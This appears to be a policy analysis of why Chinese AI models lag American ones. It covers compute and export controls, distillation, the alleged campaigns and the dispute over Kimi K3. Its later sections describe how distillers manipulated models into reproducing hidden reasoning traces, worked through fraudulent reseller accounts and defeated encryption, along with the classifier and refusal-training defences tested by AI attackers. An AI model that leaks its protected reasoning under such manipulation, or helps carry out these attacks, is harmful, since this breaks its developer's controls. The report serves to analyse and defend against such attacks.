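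Despite a disadvantage of that size, China lags by only a few months, partly because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how good its best model is. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* credits the United States with five times China's compute but expects a Chinese lag of only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many users. It estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, and argues that what matters is how much goes into a single project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise holds that China can gather enough chips for a few high-priority models. It argues that the shortage mainly limits how many frontier developers China can support, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can offer them. RAND expected the shortage to hurt more as training clusters grew,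 since matching 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs.

It is less clear whether the compute gap has changed. Epoch AI found that the difference in training compute between the best American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. It guessed, with too little data on total compute budgets to be sure, that the overall compute gap had stayed about the same, and thought this was why the capability gap had not changed much either. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap between the two countries may actually be widening. Compute could have caused part of the rise in the measured lag after January 2025, but nobody has the figures to show it.

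### Where Chinese developers get their chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei relies only on Chinese-made memory. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would still not make Huawei competitive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates similar shares of 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even assuming that Huawei would make twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate. That analysis argues for keeping export controls, but its assumption about chip production favours Huawei.

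Huawei's own statements support this. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said the company could not satisfy demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei has also raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei says linking up to 100,000 chips in one cluster can make up for the weakness of each chip. Good networking helps a developer use the chips it has, but it doesn't increase the supply.

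DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so the site would add roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents, about a fifteenth of what Anthropic was using in December 2025. DeepSeek intends to use the site to run its models. Leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

Some of those Nvidia chips arrive illegally, though estimates of how many differ. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. As indirect evidence, it cites China's record of $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, when Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times calls the quantities modest, but it was describing Nvidia's most sophisticated chips in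 September 2026, while Epoch AI's total covers several years.

The United States loosened its policy on legal chip sales before tightening it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began reviewing licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new policy, set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Its conditions include limiting total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and requiring the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

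Chinese companies could rent advanced chips more easily than they could buy them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. One supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

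On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict such rentals. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed, if the data centre later rents them to such customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files monthly reports.

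The threshold is low by frontier standards. It equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and OpenAI had more than 2,000 times that much at the end of 2025. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several working together, so a Chinese developer might still rent small, unconnected blocks of chips in different places. These would be more useful for experiments than for one large training run.

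The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving these customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days, to obtain a licence. The rule therefore cannot explain any lag measured in 2026. It may also change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals as legally contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress.

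Even without export controls, Chinese developers would struggle to buy as much compute as the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ideas that spread

Followers can make up for some of this shortage through spillovers. They pick up details from papers, new staff and gossip. Just knowing that something works can also help, because a follower can then invest in reproducing it with less fear of a dead end. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible.

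Its best-documented case comes from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its detailed architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much training compute. Knowing the general design was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the remaining ten points may have depended on details the team didn't have.

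Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several developers released their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so release dates are a poor guide to how fast the idea spread.

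Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because leaders benefit from them too. Leaders read academic papers and can study every open-weight model that followers publish. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move to the leaders, which can pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some ideas also save more compute in larger training runs, so a leader may gain more than a follower from the same paper.

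Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model, and leaders would keep improving during that time. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would probably not do if copying could replace those experiments.

These points give more reason to doubt that followers will overtake leaders than to doubt that they will stay close. Ideas can move in both directions, but a developer that is behind has more to learn from one that is ahead. If a leader tries ten approaches and a follower learns which one worked, the follower avoids most of the work of trying the other nine. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances spread quickly between countries, which leaves compute as the main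 difference. On that view, copying keeps followers' methods up to date but doesn't cancel the leaders' advantage in chips.

### How long a lag would a tenfold shortage cause?

A simple calculation can illustrate how much of the lag compute might explain. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that the compute in frontier training runs grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki that draws on Epoch AI, gives similar figures, with compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year and efficiency doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year.

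Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses equally good methods, it reaches the leader's current level when its effective compute has grown tenfold:

15^lag = 10, so lag = ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

If efficiency grows 6-fold a year instead, effective compute grows 30-fold, and the lag is ln 10 / ln 30 ≈ 0.68 years, or about 8 months.

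Epoch AI's measured lag for early 2026 was four months, or six by central estimates. At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute rises about 2.5-fold in four months, so a follower four months behind performs as if it had 1/2.5 of the leader's compute when it has 1/10. Something other than compute must account for the remaining factor of 4, or about 3 if efficiency grows 6-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation for other lags and for faster growth in efficiency. A value of 1 means compute explains the whole lag, and a lower value means the follower is doing worse than its compute predicts.

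| Yearly growth in efficiency | Predicted lag | Factor left at 4 months | At 6 months | At 8 months | At 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10.2 months | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 8.1 months | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 months | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 60-fold | 4.8 months | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Judging by their lags on public benchmarks, followers do substantially better than their compute alone would suggest, at least if efficiency grows 3- or 6-fold a year. Distillation, copying or better methods could explain the difference. On private benchmarks, where followers lag by 8 to 10 months, there is little or no difference to explain. If private benchmarks are the better guide to ability, followers are performing roughly as well as expected from their chips.

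Estimates of efficiency growth also vary widely. Besides the figures of about 3-fold and 6-fold, estimates of "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level that somebody has already reached, range from 16- to 60-fold. These would shorten the predicted lag to between five and six months. But some developers may need less compute to reach an old level because they have copied or distilled the model that got there first. A calculation that uses the catch-up figures would then count the effect of copying as ordinary progress, and the remaining factor attributed to copying would be too small.

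Compute may also be growing more slowly than 5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that overall compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If frontier training compute grew at that rate and efficiency grew 3-fold a year, a tenfold shortage of compute would produce a lag of over 13 months. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb that ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years implies that effective compute grows between about 3- and 10-fold a year, which is also slower than 15-fold.

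The tenfold ratio is just as uncertain, because it describes company budgets, and a follower that concentrates its chips on one model could come much closer to the leader's training run. At 15-fold growth, the predicted lag for a follower with a third of the leader's compute is about five months, which leaves almost nothing to explain. With a twentieth of the leader's compute, the predicted lag is about 13 months.

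Because the calculation assumes that the follower already has methods as good as the leader's, copying can explain the remaining factor of 4 only by sparing the follower experiments that the leader had to run. If the follower's methods are actually six months old, the factor becomes about 7. The calculation also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, although a new kind of training, such as the reasoning methods behind o1, can change what a given amount of compute achieves.

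People with a stake in the matter disagree about what explains the rest of the gap. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold, which is about enough to account for a factor of 3 or 4, but several of the other explanations could also account for it.

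The same formula gives a rough estimate of how tighter chip controls could affect the lag. At 15-fold growth, each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months. If every Chinese developer lost a third of its compute, the share of China's total that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling, the lag would grow by less than two months. Chips alone would lengthen the lag from four months to the nine that Tom's Hardware describes only if the compute gap became three to four times as wide. With leaders' compute growing 5-fold a year, the gap would widen that much in about a year if followers' compute grew by only 20 to 60%.

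## What distillation transfers and how much catching up it explains

On public benchmarks, followers perform as if they had three or four times the effective compute their chips would provide. American officials attribute this mainly to distillation, which leaders could make harder by changing how they sell their models. How much that would set followers back depends on what a student model can learn from another developer's model.

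### Four ways to learn from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, described the original technique in 2015. It copies the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". If p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) is the student's, training adjusts the student to minimise

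−Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v)

at every position in the text. The student learns that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Tuesday, which it could not learn from the right answer alone. But its developer needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, and closed services do not give customers that information, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out.

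A customer can still fine-tune a student on the teacher's answers by collecting prompts, sending them to the teacher, discarding the bad answers and training the student to predict the rest. The penalty at each position is now −log p_S(y), where y is the token the teacher actually wrote. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, this penalty equals the sum above, so fine-tuning gives the student a noisier form of the same training signal and needs more data. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says these datasets have typically held about a million prompts, and that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers. He thinks distillation matters most at this stage, where it gives a student its first reasoning habits.

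Customers can see a model's final answers and tool use, but usually not its full reasoning traces. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) offer some evidence that full traces are useful for training. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers, had other models compress them to between 9% and 21% of their length, and trained students on both versions. Compression made training 2 to 7.6 times faster, but the students trained on the raw traces were the most accurate. A customer who can't get the real trace can ask the model to write an imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

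The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and some tasks, such as writing a legal memo, have no answer that a program can check. A strong model can score those attempts against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Any customer can do this, but a training run involves so many attempts that grading them gets expensive. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers could afford to use Fable this way, and he doesn't expect much benefit because graders are unreliable.

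A student that has only imitated good answers has little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so on-policy distillation trains it on its own attempts. The teacher assigns a probability to each token in an attempt, and training makes the student less likely to write the tokens to which the teacher gave low probabilities. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for the whole attempt. An outside customer cannot use this method with a closed model, because the teacher has to supply probabilities for the student's text. The customer could ask for written corrections and fine-tune on them, but a developer with the teacher's weights can use the full method, whether the teacher is its own model or an open-weight one. Lambert says that post-training increasingly relies on versions of this method with several teachers.

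### What students gain

Outside customers are therefore limited to imitation and grading, and most of the evidence on gains concerns imitation. The most detailed evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 models of several sizes that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

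| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME, little more than a third of R1's score. On GPQA, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. R1 is much bigger than the table suggests, because it uses only part of its network for each token. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. This loss of ability in small students matters more to a start-up adapting a small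 model than to Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Distillation also needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that developers can distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens, less than 1/4,000 of the 18 trillion Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen2.5-72B.

The amount of compute a follower saves is harder to estimate. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach a given score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between two benchmarks, so it looks for broader comparisons. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on 6 times fewer tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper bound on the savings from distillation.

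OpenAI's "mini" models also learned from larger ones and, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This guess is weak because Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how to convert between savings in tokens, parameters and compute.

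A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers have often seen training on a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. He adds that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. A leader's newest model may therefore be less useful to a follower distilling from it than its benchmark scores suggest.

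Distillation still requires chips. The student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute it has to train on them, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### What the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study in which OpenAI tried to measure how much more a student model learns from a teacher's exact reasoning than from what customers can see. The teacher worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained two students from the same pre-trained model. One learned from what users normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools. The other had the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI tested both students on cybersecurity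 benchmarks after fine-tuning, then again after further reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, the student model trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries. After reinforcement learning, it did better only with the most computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only the advantage with more computing power, which makes the traces sound more valuable than they were.

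OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's full reasoning can limit how much hacking ability other developers gain by distilling it. Its results support this for developers that stop after fine-tuning or can use a lot of compute on each question. For developers that train further and can't use that much compute, summaries of the reasoning were at least as useful as the full reasoning.

One possible reason is the length of the answers. Griot and colleagues found that students trained on raw traces wrote answers 3 to 19 times as long as students trained on compressed traces did, so a student trained on raw traces may need a large token budget to finish its reasoning.

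OpenAI has a commercial interest in restricting distillation because it sells the models it wants to protect. Its study also doesn't measure the total benefit of distillation, because both students learned from the teacher and the difference between them leaves out what they both gained.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reached a stronger conclusion in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a real copyist would go on to reinforcement learning. Using data easily available to customers of current services, they improved student models' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. Lambert, by contrast, thinks a copyist would find it very hard to train on a closed model's output without the reasoning tokens. The two views are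 compatible if visible outputs contain enough information to reconstruct approximate traces, the condition Javaheri and colleagues set, and Lambert could still be right about outputs that contain only an answer.

### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic published more detailed allegations that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

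| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It alleges that the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also says it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic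 also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China.

Alibaba was later accused of 28.8 million exchanges, more than the other three developers combined. Google has reported campaigns of over 100 million prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, although the company attributed earlier attempts to companies and researchers worldwide.

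These counts measure effort better than benefit. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, since Ai2's comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Interconnects expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have made a negligible difference. At the same length, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion needed to distil R1. But DeepSeek allegedly used them for several purposes, and grading an answer usually takes far fewer tokens than solving a hard problem.

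There is stronger public evidence that Chinese researchers train on the outputs of American models in general. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

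The papers describe this work openly, so no one disputes that it happened. But these projects involve thousands of examples or fairly small student models, and reveal little about how Moonshot or DeepSeek trains its best model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

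Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation. When American officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. The Chinese government has also called the American companies' accusations groundless. Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, one person familiar with the discussions told Reuters.

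### Core strategy or shrinking advantage

The American government's most detailed case is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also argue that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of data obtained through distillation.

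The agencies infer how important distillation is from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Heavy use suggests that the companies find American models' outputs valuable, but it doesn't show how well they would do without them.

Part of the advisory is also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six and a half months after R1 and ten weeks after R1's May update. GPT-5 therefore cannot have been a teacher for R1, though the agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models. Their list of Moonshot's teachers also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

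Lambert expects distillation to keep losing importance because reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. Fine-tuning used to supply much more of the improvement over the base model, so copying a teacher model's answers had a larger effect. Now, after fine-tuning, a developer aiming for the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the student must learn from its own attempts, which no other model can write for it, and generating them uses most of the computing power.

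In February 2026 he gave distillation more weight, saying it probably explained a large part of the catching up. But that same month, responding to Anthropic, he wrote in Interconnects that he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' post-training, or say that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure.

Distillation could save a lot of time even if it supplied a smaller share of a model's final performance. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it works badly when a student model almost never succeeds. A few thousand good examples can help the student succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts. This fits Javaheri and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning "lowers the bar" for effective distillation.

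Lambert himself thinks distillation is probably very useful when a model moves into a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillers can aim their prompts at particular skills and that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". If they are right, distillation mostly reduces the time followers need to catch up after a leader develops something new. That would help to explain why followers now reproduce new kinds of ability faster than they reproduced GPT-4, although copying ideas could also speed them up.

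### The dispute over Kimi K3

Six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. The September advisory repeats the claim and describes the amount of data as "significant". Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation, and researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

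Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before the announcement, but the model was unavailable for part of that month. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) counts only from 1 July and reports doubts that 15 days would have been enough for large-scale distillation.

Those dates rule out Fable as a source for most of K3's training. Epoch AI allows about three months for a large training run, so Moonshot must have done most or all of the pre-training before Fable came out. Fine-tuning data takes much less time to collect. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. Anthropic also says Moonshot got Claude to turn saved reasoning data back into full traces. If the customer requests were as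 long as Interconnects assumed for the earlier campaigns, they produced between 3 and 7.5 billion tokens, about as many as the R1 distillation needed.

Moonshot could therefore have gathered a useful dataset from Fable before mid-July. But it would then have had to filter the data, fine-tune K3 and run or repeat much of the reinforcement learning in the time left. Lambert thinks Fable, as a teacher, probably had no impact on K3, though it could help Moonshot's later models.

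OpenAI's evidence from the same month has limited relevance to K3, because most of the requests it covers came too late to have shaped the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning that began at low volume at the start of July. They peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot announced K3, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to a single actor. The campaign is evidence that people connected to Moonshot wanted the reasoning traces, but it is unclear whether they got many.

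K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot of this and a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found the same claim in a significant share of K3's answers. Lambert explains that models pick up such phrases when they train on another model's text. Moonshot therefore quite likely trained K3 on text from Claude, but this doesn't show that the text came from Fable. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges months before Fable came out, and the American agencies name several older Claude models among the models K3 learned from. Moonshot could also have collected some of Claude's text from public web pages.

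Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. If so, extra compute may account for some of the progress that officials attribute to distilling Claude, which would weaken the case for distillation as the main explanation.

The public evidence on K3 fits Lambert's account of Fable better than the agencies' account. It is less useful for judging the agencies' broader claim, because older Claude models could have helped K3 considerably. Testing that would require retraining K3 without Claude's outputs, which only Moonshot could do.

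### What distillation could be worth in months

The calculation used earlier for chips can convert Epoch AI's guess into a delay. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of k, the saving equals (ln k / ln 15) years of compute growth.

| Compute saved by distillation | Worth at 15-fold yearly growth | At 30-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
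| 2-fold | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3-fold | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 5-fold | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |

A threefold saving would therefore amount to four or five months, about the same as the measured lag in early 2026. Followers would probably lose less than that if leaders blocked distillation of their models, because they would keep the data they already have and could use open-weight models as teachers or put more work into their own data. The delay would also take time to appear, since models already in training would be largely unaffected.

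Distillation may also raise followers' published test scores more than their general abilities. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but less well in general, and followers are further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. If distillation causes some of that difference, losing it would set followers back less than the table suggests.

The next few generations of Chinese models may provide better evidence. Anthropic claims in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) to have cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If distillation has been saving followers four or five months, models trained after that cut should lag noticeably further behind, unless followers distill from other models instead. But the limits on rented chips take full effect in February 2027, so a longer lag next year could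 come from either those limits or the loss of distilled data.

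## Defences against distillation and how well they work

Leaders have become much better at hiding their models' reasoning, but there is little evidence that they can stop a rival from learning from the answers they sell. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that attacks on hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That result and the 90 to 99% cut Anthropic claims both concern reasoning traces. Premise 2, that leaders can cut off their outputs and still sell their models, also depends on how much a follower can learn from what customers have to see.

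### Keeping the reasoning hidden

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI also sends the full reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block. The software returns the block with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without OpenAI having to store it, according to Tom's Hardware.

According to OpenAI, distillers in the July 2026 campaign bypassed the encryption by manipulating the models into reproducing the reasoning. That summer, independent researchers found related weaknesses at all three companies by getting a weaker model to write out a stronger one's encrypted reasoning. The researchers could not repeat the attacks after the companies responded.

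The first type of defence limits where a trace can be used. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI ties each GPT-6.2 trace to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read it. If someone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Anthropic similarly restricts each Claude Sonnet 5.5 trace to the organisation that made the request, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

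OpenAI also trains its models on attempted attacks so that they learn to refuse them. Separate models, called classifiers, check requests for signs of an attack. They also check the model's responses, and anything it sends to outside tools, for leaked reasoning.

OpenAI tested these defences together by having six AI models attack its systems. The models had no access to the systems' inner workings and adapted their attacks as they went.

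| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is smaller than the 270-fold drop in the first row because a distiller can choose the easier target, which was reasoning from earlier requests before the update and is now reasoning from the current request. If these rates held outside the test, a distiller who wanted 100,000 traces would need about 11 million attempts, 60 times the 185,000 needed before the update.

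The rates may not hold outside the test, though. They are averages over six attackers that OpenAI chose, and a distiller needs only one method that works reliably until OpenAI notices it, which a very low average doesn't rule out. The test also changed the model and all its safeguards at once, so it doesn't show which defence caused the low rates.

*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted became "10 to 100 times lower", a figure Anthropic drew from real traffic. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and no outsider has audited the count.

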